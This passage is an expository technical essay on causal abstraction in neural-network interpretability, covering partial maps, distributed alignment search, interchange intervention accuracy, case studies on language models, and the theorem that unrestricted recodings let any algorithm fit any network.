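| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
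| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The larger version uses three shapes, each encoded by two numbers, and has 81 possible inputs. There are 6,561 ways to combine a base input with one source input, and 531,441 ways to combine it with two, one for each gate. Geiger and colleagues verified the match by computer.

### Maps that leave some values out

The match breaks down if we let the inputs be arbitrary real numbers. On the input (1, 0, 0.001, 0), the first pair differs by 1 and the second by 0.001. Both pairs differ, so the circuit's answer is 1. But the network's output is

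$$0.999 - 0.99 \times 1.001 = 0.00801,$$

which is positive, so we read it as 0. In general, the network gives the wrong answer whenever both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 raises this limit to 1,999. A weight of exactly 1 removes the limit, but then the output is 0 on every input and the network no longer computes anything.

No other way of reading $B_1$ would help. Suppose $(h_1, h_2)$ is (0, 0), (0.001, 0) or (1, 0). If the second pair matches, these three values lead to answers of 1, 0 and 0. If the second pair differs by 1, they lead to 0, 0 and 1. No two of the three give the same answers in both cases, so a variable with only two values can't represent them all.

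Geiger and colleagues therefore allow the maps to be *partial*, meaning undefined for some values. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the first pair of hidden units can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the map for $B_1$ only has to cover these. It leaves out (1, 1), which no input produces because at least one of the two units is always 0. A map defined everywhere would assign "same" to (1, 1) because the two units are equal, but the later units would treat it as a difference of 2.

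Beckers and Halpern require maps to be defined for every value. By their definition, the circuit isn't a constructive abstraction of this network unless we first restrict the values its units can take.

*Causal Abstraction* gives a procedure for building partial maps. The experimenter chooses a group of units for each variable of the simpler model and decides how the network's inputs correspond to the simpler model's inputs. For each input, the procedure runs both models and maps the values in each group to the value of its variable. The map is undefined for unit values that never occur. If two inputs produce the same values in a group but different values of its variable, no map exists, and the proposed match fails before any intervention.

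With partial maps, the claim that the circuit describes the network covers only some interventions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) uses the term *interchange abstraction* for a weaker relation that covers only values the network itself produces. It still includes unfamiliar combinations of those values, so it can reveal mistakes that normal runs don't. But it gives no guarantee for interventions that push a unit outside its usual range, such as adding a large vector to a layer's activations.

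### Changing the variables

Constructive abstraction has a more basic limitation, because it assumes the network's original variables are the right starting point. A detailed model of a fluid might list the position and momentum of every particle, while a simpler one gives the density and momentum in each region of space. Particles move between regions, so no fixed group of particles belongs to a region. Even with two particles and two regions, the number of particles in each region depends on both particles' positions. The fluid model is therefore not a constructive abstraction of the particle model, although it is a highly successful simplification.

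The problem disappears if we first describe the particles by what is present at each point in space instead of listing them one by one. This description loses only the labels of identical particles, and it gives each region its own fixed group of variables. We could also let the groups depend on where the particles currently are, but that would require a different definition.

The same difficulty arises in neural networks when concepts don't line up with individual units. Suppose two units hold $n_1$ and $n_2$, and the two concepts of interest are $n_1 + n_2$ and $n_1 - n_2$. Fixing $n_1$ at 0 makes each concept the negative of the other but doesn't fix the value of either. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) uses concepts along tilted directions like these as examples of strong abstractions that aren't constructive, contrary to Beckers and Halpern's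 conjecture.

I don't think this refutes the original conjecture. Beckers and Halpern only allow interventions that fix the values of individual variables, and no such intervention sets $n_1 + n_2$ while leaving $n_1 - n_2$ free, so the model with these two concepts isn't a strong abstraction by their definition. But the example shows that their definitions are too narrow for many networks.

Geiger and colleagues use a *translation*, which recodes the network's variables invertibly and so loses no information. To intervene on a recoded variable, we let the network compute its values as usual, recode them, overwrite the variable we want to change, and convert everything back. *Causal Abstraction* proves that the recoded network is an exact transformation of the original under these interventions.

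Rotations are the simplest useful case. *Causal Abstraction* describes a small model in which two units hold the two input bits rotated by 20 degrees. On the input (1, 1), the units hold about 1.28 and 0.60, and on (0, 1) they hold about 0.34 and 0.94. Changing only the first bit therefore changes both units. If we rotate the values back, each bit has its own variable, and we can set either bit without changing the other.

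### A circuit that stores a different pair of variables

Not every translation is linear. Geiger and colleagues use the circuit from the first section whose inner units store whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is. They call it $M^*$. With $E$ again for the equality test, its rules are

$$D_1 = E(A_1, A_2), \qquad D_2 = E\bigl(E(A_1,A_2),\ E(A_3,A_4)\bigr), \qquad C = D_2.$$

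The translation reads the original circuit's gates off these units in the same way as before:

$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = E(D_1, D_2).$$

We can also map back, because $D_2 = E(B_1, B_2)$. The four states (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of $M^*$ become (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), respectively.

This recoding preserves every transition. It maps the inner state that each input produces to the correct values of $B_1$ and $B_2$, and each of the four inner states leads to the output that the original circuit gives for the recoded values. So closure holds on all states, including any that we create by hand, and the map between the inner states is an isomorphism. If we compared only states and transitions, $M^*$ and the original circuit would be equivalent.

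The difference appears when we intervene on one variable at a time, because changing $D_1$ alone changes both $B_1$ and $B_2$. On the input (0, 0, 1, 1), both $D_1$ and $D_2$ are 1. To set $B_1$ to 0 and leave $B_2$ at 1, we have to set $D_1$ to 0 and $D_2$ to $E(0, 1) = 0$. The output then becomes 0, as the original circuit predicts.

To do this on every input, we have to replace the rules of both units:

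$$D_1 = 0, \qquad D_2 = E\bigl(0,\ E(A_3, A_4)\bigr).$$

The new $D_2$ is 1 exactly when the second pair differs. (Geiger and colleagues write that $D_1$ should be 1 for this intervention, but by their own map that would set $B_1$ to 1.)

If $B_2$ is already fixed at 1, setting $B_1$ to 0 must make $D_2$ a constant, $E(0,1) = 0$, instead of letting it depend on $A_3$ and $A_4$ again. An intervention on a recoded variable must therefore modify the rules currently in place. Geiger and colleagues require such operations to behave like ordinary interventions in two ways. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on the same variable must replace the earlier one. Flipping a variable's value fails the second requirement, because flipping it twice restores the original value.

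The original circuit is not a constructive abstraction of $M^*$ when $B_1$ and $B_2$ are read in this way, because both depend on $D_1$. It is, however, an *abstraction-under-translation*, meaning a constructive abstraction of $M^*$ after an invertible recoding. The definition depends on which recodings we permit, such as all invertible linear maps or all invertible functions. $M^*$ meets the definition if we permit the recoding above, but we might reasonably hesitate to say that it works like the original circuit. One of the circuit's two intermediate results has no unit of its own in $M^*$, and changing the other requires a coordinated change to two rules.

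Geiger and colleagues define implementing a computation as abstraction-under-translation, provided the class of recodings is suitable. The choice of class matters in practice. For a network trained on the pair-matching task, earlier work found no constructive abstraction in terms of the original units, but rotating one hidden layer was enough to produce one.

An invertible recoding can't let us set every concept independently if a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Englberger and Dhami consider three concepts that correspond to three directions in the plane of two units. Any two of the concepts determine the third, so we can't set all three independently. This matters for language models because many researchers believe that each layer represents far more concepts than it has units.

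### A common form for the definitions

Lorenz and Tull bring most of these definitions into one framework using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. They describe a model by the queries we can ask about it, such as "what is the output on this input if we set this variable to that value?" An abstraction pairs queries about the simpler model with queries about the network and requires each pair to have matching answers. Exact transformation, constructive abstraction, interchange abstraction and abstractions that use a recoding differ mainly in which queries they include and how they pair them.

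Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter relation, in which the results of whole runs must match and each rule of the simpler model must also match a particular part of the network. They report that Englberger and Dhami's definition, once corrected, is a special case of this relation. Their framework also covers quantum circuits, so a simple causal model could in principle explain a trained quantum circuit.

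*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) connects constructive abstraction to $\alpha$-abstraction, a definition that other researchers developed separately. The two are equivalent if each combination of values of the model's variables results from some setting of the external inputs. Deterministic networks rarely meet this condition. Even in the three-gate circuit, no input makes $B_1$ and $B_2$ equal while $C$ is zero, and only an intervention on $C$ can do so.

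## How an abstraction is searched for and scored in a trained network

The three-gate circuit matched the thirteen-unit network because the people who proposed the match had chosen the network's weights and knew which units corresponded to each gate. In a trained network, researchers have to find these correspondences. One common approach, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where," is to propose a simpler model and then search the network's activations for that model's variables.

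Early on, researchers searched by trying one group of units after another. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) replaced this with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a suitable rotation of a layer's activations.

### Distributed alignment search step by step

For a single variable of the simpler model, the procedure is as follows:

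1. Propose a simpler model and pick a variable in it, such as the gate $B_2$.
2. Choose a place in the network (a layer and, in a transformer, a token position) and the number of dimensions $k$ that the variable may occupy there.
3. Draw many pairs of inputs, each with a base and a source.
4. For each pair, copy the variable's value from the source run of the simpler model into its base run, and note the output. This is the target.
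5. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both activation vectors. Replace $k$ coordinates of the base vector with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
6. Adjust the rotation so that the network's output moves towards the target. The network's weights and the simpler model stay fixed.
7. Freeze the rotation and test it on new pairs. The share of pairs on which the network's output equals the target is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA).

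Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the base and source activations, with $n$ numbers each. Let $R$ be a matrix with $n$ rows and $k$ columns, where the columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Step 5 then reduces to

$$h = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b).$$

The $k$ numbers $R^\top h$ now come from the source, and the part of $h$ orthogonal to the subspace keeps its base value. If the simpler model has several variables, each gets its own subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) assigns the remaining dimensions to activity that has no effect on the task.

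Write $y_{b,s}$ for the target and $P_R(y_{b,s})$ for the probability that the network gives it after the swap. DAS minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log P_R(y_{b,s}).$$

It can't train on the IIA directly, because that score changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

The experimenter still has to choose $k$, usually by trying several values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this choice with a variant called Boundless DAS, which learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate. The swap takes the source's value in that proportion. DAS could also use non-linear invertible maps, but unrestricted maps of this kind can fit almost anything.

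### One swap by hand

Suppose that a network solves the pair-matching task and that two of its units hold a rotated version of the gates:

$$h_1 = 0.8B_1 - 0.6B_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.6B_1 + 0.8B_2.$$

The network outputs 1 if $h_2 = 7h_1$ and 0 otherwise, which gives the right answer in all four cases.

On the base input (0, 0, 1, 0), only the first pair matches, so $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, and the units hold (0.8, 0.6). On the source input (0, 1, 0, 0), only the second pair matches, and the units hold (−0.6, 0.8). The network outputs 0 on both. If we copy $B_2$ from the source into the base run, both gates are 1, so the circuit predicts an output of 1.

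To do the same in the network, we compute the rotated coordinates

$$z_1 = 0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2, \qquad z_2 = -0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2.$$

The rotated coordinates are (1, 0) for the base and (0, 1) for the source. Replacing the base's second coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives the activations (0.2, 1.4). Since 1.4 is 7 times 0.2, the network outputs 1, as predicted.

Copying the unit $h_2$ instead would give (0.8, 0.8) and an output of 0. Over all 256 pairs of base and source inputs, copying either unit in place of $B_2$ gives an IIA of 62.5%, while copying $z_2$ gives 100%. The right rotation is about 37 degrees. In a trained network, the output probabilities change smoothly with the angle, so gradient descent can find that angle.

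### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues trained small feedforward networks on this task, with random vectors as the objects. The networks had three layers of 16 or 32 units and were fully accurate, even on objects they had not seen in training. The table gives the best IIA in the first hidden layer for three simpler models. All three models solve the task perfectly, so ordinary testing couldn't distinguish them.

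| Inner variables of the simpler model | DAS | Nearest match without rotation | Search over groups of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Guessing gives a score of about 0.5 here, so the networks don't follow the third model. The first model fits perfectly after a rotation, but only in the first layer. Its best score in the second layer was 0.67.

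These scores come from the pairs used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. The evidence against a match without rotation is also incomplete. The search covered only groups of neighbouring units, although the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. The other comparison replaced the learned rotation with the nearest one that only reorders units or flips their signs. A scattered group of units might have scored higher than either.

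A subspace with a perfect IIA may still store more than the proposed variable. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, which they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". The simpler model checks whether the first word implies the second, then reverses the answer if the sentences contain a negation. Using DAS, they found a subspace in layer 9 for each of these two variables, with an IIA of 100%.

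They then searched inside the subspace for the word relation, using a second rotation, and found a smaller subspace for the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The larger subspace therefore stored the two words, and later layers could still work out the relation between them. In the equality networks, the same test scored 51%, so there the subspace stored the result of the comparison without the objects. (The paper prints the same nine scores for the search over groups of units in both tasks, which is probably a copying error.)

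### Months and sums in a language model

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applies DAS to Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer language model, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The paper proposes that the model uses ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, 8 + 6 = 14, and a later step converts 14 into February. Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in their activations, so the model might instead find the answer by moving six steps around that circle, which amounts to addition modulo 12.

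They first used DAS to locate the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. They searched at the last token, before and after the MLP in every layer, with subspaces of up to 16 dimensions out of 4,096. The table shows the best IIA on held-out pairs at layer 18. They measured the first two variables before the MLP and the answer after it.

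| Task | Starting value | Amount to add | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the score for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, so this MLP probably combines the two inputs.

These scores aren't evidence for ordinary addition over movement around a circle, since both models contain all three variables. The models differ in what the state should contain after layer 18. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they should produce the same state if the network adds modulo 12, but different states if it computes the plain sum first.

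To test this, Feucht and colleagues swapped the answer's subspace between tasks. When they copied it from a month question into a plain addition problem, the model usually output the month question's sum. "Six months after August" gave 14 (8 + 6), and sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both correspond to March. In over 60% of cases, the model output either the predicted number or a number exactly 100 higher, and it never output a month. In the other direction, copying the subspace from 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer February. Across the three cyclic tasks, these reverse swaps worked at least 40% of the time.

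I think this is strong evidence against a purely circular calculation for months, because the two models make opposite predictions and the network's behavior matches one of them. The evidence for weekdays is weaker. The results fitted only after the researchers numbered Monday as 5, but a related experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers weekdays.

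The held-out scores are also weaker evidence of generalization than they seem. There are only 288 month questions, and the experiment used only those that the model answers correctly, about 65%. The 3,584 training pairs were drawn from this set, so nearly every question in a test pair also occurred in training. The scores show that the subspace works for new combinations of these questions, but it may not work for new questions.

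### What a score below 100% can mean

An IIA of 80% might mean that the simpler model is wrong, or that it is right but the search used the wrong layer or too few dimensions. The network may also make mistakes, so many experiments use only inputs that it answers correctly.

We also need to know what a useless alignment would score. If the chosen subspace has no effect on the output, the swap changes nothing, and the IIA is the share of pairs for which the simpler model predicts no change. This share is 50% in the pair-matching example. If 80% of the test pairs happened to have the same value of the variable in both inputs, an irrelevant subspace would score at least 80%. (Very wide networks can produce high scores for other reasons, even without training.)

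The simpler model may also be right about some inputs and wrong about others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, give a method for telling which. They connect two inputs in a graph if swaps in both directions give the outputs the simpler model predicts. Then they look for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist, and train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to such a group.

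Their first example is a small language model that they trained to compute

$$o_5 = (o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3,$$

where $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ each compare two tokens and are true half the time. When they used DAS to look for the final answer $o_5$, it found an early site with an IIA of about 78%. Suppose that this site only stores $o_3$. The swap then gives the wrong result when $o_3$ is false in the source and "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. If the three comparisons are independent, this happens with probability

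$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{3}{16},$$

so we would expect an IIA of about 81%, close to the observed score. The method split the inputs by whether "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was true, which revealed the missing variable. Repeating the procedure on that variable recovered the whole formula. The results also excluded an equivalent formula, "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)", which gives the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

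Li and colleagues then tested a pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. They tested the hypothesis that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the answer from there. Only 24% of input pairs were connected in the graph. The well-explained group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. On new inputs about these four positions, the IIA was 90%. Position therefore seems to explain how the model retrieves answers from statements near the ends of the list, but the model must rely on something else for those in the middle.

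But a high score within a group can be misleading. In a third experiment, the variable was the language spoken in a city, and the overall IIA was 14.3%. The method found groups with an IIA of about 98%, but each consisted almost entirely of cities with the same language, either English or Spanish. When both cities have the same language, the swap should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would score just as well. The groups in the Gemma experiment are more informative because they contain several positions, and swaps between different positions should change the answer.

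### Testing the score on known systems

A score is hard to judge on trained networks because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, therefore collected ten systems with known explanations, including a gas, a predator-prey simulation, a microprocessor and a transformer whose weights come directly from a written program. They also made incorrect explanations for each system, then tested more than thirty metrics to see whether they distinguished the correct explanations from the incorrect ones.

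Metrics based on interventions did best overall. But in six further experiments, each with a subtle, deliberate error, IIA detected only two.

IIA does not detect every difference between a network and a simpler model. The test copies only values that the network produces by itself, compares only the final outputs, and never changes the parts of the network that the simpler model leaves out. Suppose a network's output is $B$ when a unit $U$ is 0, and the opposite of $B$ when $U$ is 1. If $U$ is 0 on every input, no swap changes it. A simpler model that ignores $U$ then has an IIA of 100%, although setting $U$ to 1 would make all of the model's predictions wrong.

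Méloux and colleagues propose the *causal abstraction error* (CAE) as a replacement:

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[D\bigl(H_\nu,\ \tau(N_\mu)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $\nu$ is a random intervention on the simpler model $H$, and $\mu$ is a corresponding intervention on the network $N$. The state map $\tau$ converts the network's result into values of the simpler model, and $D$ measures how far these are from the simpler model's own result. An intervention may set several variables at once, and some trials also add noise to the parts the simpler model leaves out. CAE detected all six errors, but it missed two of them without the added noise.

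The stricter test has drawbacks. To choose $\mu$, the experimenter must know which network states correspond to each value of a variable, whereas IIA can copy a state from another run. The noise can also push a system into states it would never otherwise reach, and in one experiment this raised the error of the correct explanation. The unit $U$ matters a great deal if we plan to edit the network, but it may not if we only want to predict what the network does on ordinary inputs. Only one of the ten systems is a neural network, and it wasn't trained, so the benchmark is better evidence about what IIA fails to detect than about how often this causes problems in practice.

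### How many swaps are enough

An IIA is usually an estimate from a sample of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as the average of a score over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. For $n$ independent swaps, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the estimate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Feucht and colleagues tested each subspace on 512 pairs. At 95% confidence the margin is 6 percentage points, so their score of 85.2% for the month answer is compatible with anything from about 79% to 91%. They also chose the size of each subspace by its score on these test pairs, which makes the best score slightly too optimistic. Allowing for a choice among eight sizes widens the margin to 7.5 points.

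The formula assumes that the experimenter fixes $n$ in advance. Someone who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good will sometimes stop when it is high by chance. Asiaee's simplest solution is a wider interval that remains valid however often the experimenter checks. At 512 pairs, its margin is almost 13 points. A more elaborate version adapts to how much the scores vary and usually needs far fewer swaps. In one test, it needed 64 swaps instead of 1,141 to establish that the fidelity was at least 90%.

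The choice of interventions can matter more than the sample size. Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and simplified it by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped the values of a random selection of the remaining units between two images. The simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Since the same simplification produced both results, an IIA means little unless we know which swaps it covers.

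Detecting rare errors requires large samples. If a simpler model is wrong on 1% of swaps, 30 random swaps have a 26% chance of revealing an error, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Asiaee's method lets the experimenter concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results so that the estimate still refers to the original distribution. More sampling does not correct for a poorly chosen metric.

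### Learning the simpler model from activations

All these methods require someone to propose the simpler model first. This is a problem for a network that predicts protein structures, for example, since nobody knows what algorithm to propose. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the simpler model from the network's activations.

One approach is to assume that units influence each other only through a small number of hidden factors. For example, if units 1 and 2 affect units 5 and 6 only through their sum, that sum is a factor. This resembles the low-rank networks discussed earlier, but the restriction applies to the pattern of which units influence which. The factors and the rules between them form the simpler model.

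Saulus and colleagues prove that this model is a uniform transformation of the original system. Unlike fixing one vote in the earlier example with 99 voters, intervening on a single unit also has a counterpart in the model. The counterpart changes the rule of every factor that the unit feeds into, instead of setting the factor to a fixed value.

Different sets of factors could explain the same data, so the method needs a further assumption. Each factor must have at least one unit that influences only that factor and at least one unit influenced only by that factor. The pattern of influences between units then determines the factors' connections, apart from the order in which the factors are listed. The factors' values remain ambiguous, because we could relabel them and adjust the rules to compensate. If each factor is a weighted sum of units, only the scale and a constant shift remain undetermined.

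In simulated systems that met these assumptions, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. This is less impressive given that randomly rotated versions of the true factors also score fairly high. In one set of tests, they scored between 0.64 and 0.70, while the learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93. When all the rules were non-linear, the learned factors' correlation fell to 0.63, although a measure that also detects non-linear relationships gave higher scores.

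Moving to trained networks is a large step, which Saulus and colleagues take with five small networks that decide whether a number is divisible by 6, each with 96 hidden units. In an ordinary network, nearly every unit in one layer has some effect on every unit in the next, so a few factors can describe the network only approximately. DAS remains useful after the factors are found, because someone still has to work out what they mean and test that interpretation.

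### Whether rotation is needed

If a variable had its own set of neurons, an experimenter could swap those neurons directly and wouldn't need a rotation. Whether this is likely depends on the part of the network. Each neuron in a transformer's MLP applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so rotating those inputs would change what the network computes. The residual stream has no such function, so if we rotated it and adjusted all the weights that read from it and write to it, the outputs would stay the same, apart from the effects of the rescaling step. So there is no general reason for a variable in the residual stream to line up with single coordinates, even if every MLP neuron has a clear role.

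*Arithmetic in the Wild* reports both kinds of structure. After using DAS to find the subspace for the sum in the residual stream, Feucht and colleagues looked for MLP neurons in layer 18 that write mainly into it. They found 28, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in that layer. These neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10 or more. For example, one of the two neurons with a cycle of 2 responds to odd sums and the other to even sums. Setting all 28 to zero reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%.

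Each of these neurons is fairly easy to describe, but the sum is spread across all of them. To swap the sum without a rotation, an experimenter would have to know the whole set of neurons, which was itself found with the help of a rotation.

In the equality networks, a rotation helped even though the hidden units apply a nonlinear function. But these networks have at most 32 units per layer, and the search for a match without rotation was incomplete. To compare the two approaches fairly, someone would have to swap in values from another run, once for a chosen set of neurons and once for a DAS subspace for the same variable, and score both on new inputs. Feucht and colleagues switched neurons off, which shows that the sum depends on them but not that copying their values from another run would produce that run's sum.

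## Why unrestricted maps let any algorithm fit any network

Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation, but the definition of abstraction-under-translation permits any invertible recoding. If we allow every such recoding, almost any network matches almost any algorithm that solves the same task. Philosophers faced an earlier version of this problem when they asked what makes a physical object a computer.

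### Rocks that compute

Suppose a physical system implements a computation whenever some map takes the system's successive states to those of the computation. Under this definition, a rock warming in the sun implements the two-state parity machine. On the input 1, 0, 1, the machine goes through the states even, odd, odd, even. The rock has a different temperature at each of nine, ten, eleven and twelve o'clock, so we map the first and last temperatures to "even" and the other two to "odd". With more readings, we could match the rock to a run of any other program.

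Geiger and colleagues trace the best-known arguments of this kind to the philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992). These "triviality arguments" targeted theories that treated each state of a computation as a single unstructured item and put hardly any limits on the map.

The rock doesn't match the parity machine on inputs that didn't occur. If the second input had been 1, the machine would have returned to "even", but the rock would have warmed up exactly as before. David Chalmers answered the triviality arguments by requiring a match in such cases as part of the definition of implementing a computation. In his account, the state of a computation is a list of components, each of which must correspond to its own part of the physical system. These parts must affect one another as the computation's rules prescribe, even in situations that never arise.

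Constructive abstraction makes similar demands, and Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as a precise version of Chalmers's idea. They require the computation to be an abstraction of the system after a suitable recoding, which rules out the rock. But if every invertible recoding is allowed, the old problem returns for neural networks.

### The premises of the theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, after some invertible recoding of each layer, if five premises hold:

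1. The inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of finite texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads the rest of the network to produce it, without a tie.
4. The network has enough room. Each variable of the algorithm gets a unit of its own, in layers that respect the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
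5. The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs agree with the algorithm's.

The match covers all interchange interventions, including those that copy a value from a run in which the experimenter had already intervened.

The second premise means that every state still contains all the information in the input, so we can compute any variable of the algorithm from that state. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights satisfy this premise with probability 1, assuming unlimited numerical precision. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two identical states.

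The premise fails for the hand-built network of thirteen units, whose first hidden row is (0, 0, 0, 0) on both inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The rival circuit compares $A_1$ with $A_3$ and $A_2$ with $A_4$, so both of its inner gates are 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. A single network state would have to represent both pairs of gate values, so no map, however complicated, can find the rival's gates in this network. Some algorithms therefore can't be mapped onto networks that discard information.

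The third premise can fail in language models because a final layer with too few dimensions may never rank certain tokens first. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

### The construction on four inputs

A network with two hidden units shows how the proof works. It takes two bits as input and outputs the first. Each hidden unit is −1 if its bit is 0 and 1 if its bit is 1, and the output is 1 when the first hidden unit is positive. Nothing after the hidden layer uses the second bit.

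Here is an absurdly roundabout algorithm for the same task, with $E$ again for the equality test:

$$B = E(X_1, X_2), \qquad C = E(B, X_2).$$

The algorithm compares the two bits, then compares the result with the second bit, which always gives back the first bit. To make this algorithm an abstraction of the network, we start by numbering the four hidden states the network visits.

| Input | Hidden state | Number | $B$ | Output |
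|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The recoding gives each hidden state two new coordinates, both equal to the state's number. So (−1, −1) becomes (1, 1), (−1, 1) becomes (2, 2), and so on. We read $B$ from the first coordinate, where 1 and 4 mean $B = 1$, and 2 and 3 mean $B = 0$. The second coordinate still identifies the base input, so it gives us $X_2$ for the algorithm's last step.

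An interchange intervention on $B$ replaces the base's first coordinate with the source's. With the base input (0, 1) and the source input (0, 0), the result is (1, 2), a combination that no input produces. The algorithm then has $B = 1$ and $X_2 = 1$, so it outputs 1, although both original runs output 0. To make the network also output 1, we can choose a recoding that pairs (1, 2) with any unused hidden state whose first unit is positive, such as (5, 0).

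There are 12 such mixed combinations. The algorithm outputs 1 for six of them, which we pair with unused states that have a positive first unit. We pair the other six with unused states that have a negative first unit. No two combinations share a state, so the recoding is invertible, and we can extend it to the remaining states. The IIA over all 16 pairs of inputs is 100%.

The network passes because we wrote the algorithm's answers into the map. The network itself only provides spare states for each output. If we allow only rotations, the best possible IIA in this example is 62.5%.

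In a deeper network, the proof repeats this step layer by layer. There are always spare states, because the visited and mixed states are countable, while a continuous region of states produces each output.

Every coordinate identifies the entire visited state, so we could equally have put $B$ in the second one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under intervention doesn't tell us where a network represents a variable. The theorem also doesn't cover values that no run produces. If we set the first coordinate to 1.01 instead of 1, the construction gives no reason to expect the right output.

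### Maps learned by gradient descent

Even if a suitable map exists, gradient descent may not find it. To test whether it could, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, in which every layer has an exact inverse. They trained it on interchange interventions in the usual way.

The first experiments used the pair-matching task and networks with three layers of 16 units. With rotations, the two algorithms that compare pairs scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored the results of its comparisons. With a ten-layer reversible map, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. Even on untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

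(They also tried swapping units without any recoding. Their search added one unit at a time, so it could find scattered groups that the original DAS experiments would have missed. It generally did worse than a rotation.)

The language models had to identify indirect objects, as in the earlier sentence where John gives Mary a drink. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. If so, the algorithm outputs the second name, and otherwise the first. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and swapped half of the recoded dimensions in the middle layer.

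With random weights, the alignment was perfect at every model size. Only the two larger models learned the task during training. The reversible map could also align the trained 31M and 70M models, which never learned it, but less accurately than their untrained versions.

These results go beyond the theorem, whose fifth premise requires the network to solve the task. A network that gets ordinary inputs wrong can't match the algorithm exactly, because a swap that uses the same input twice changes nothing, so the network still gives the wrong answer. But random pairs rarely contain the same input twice, so the IIA can still be close to 100%. Sutter and colleagues report each network's ordinary accuracy next to the IIA, so readers can see when this happens.

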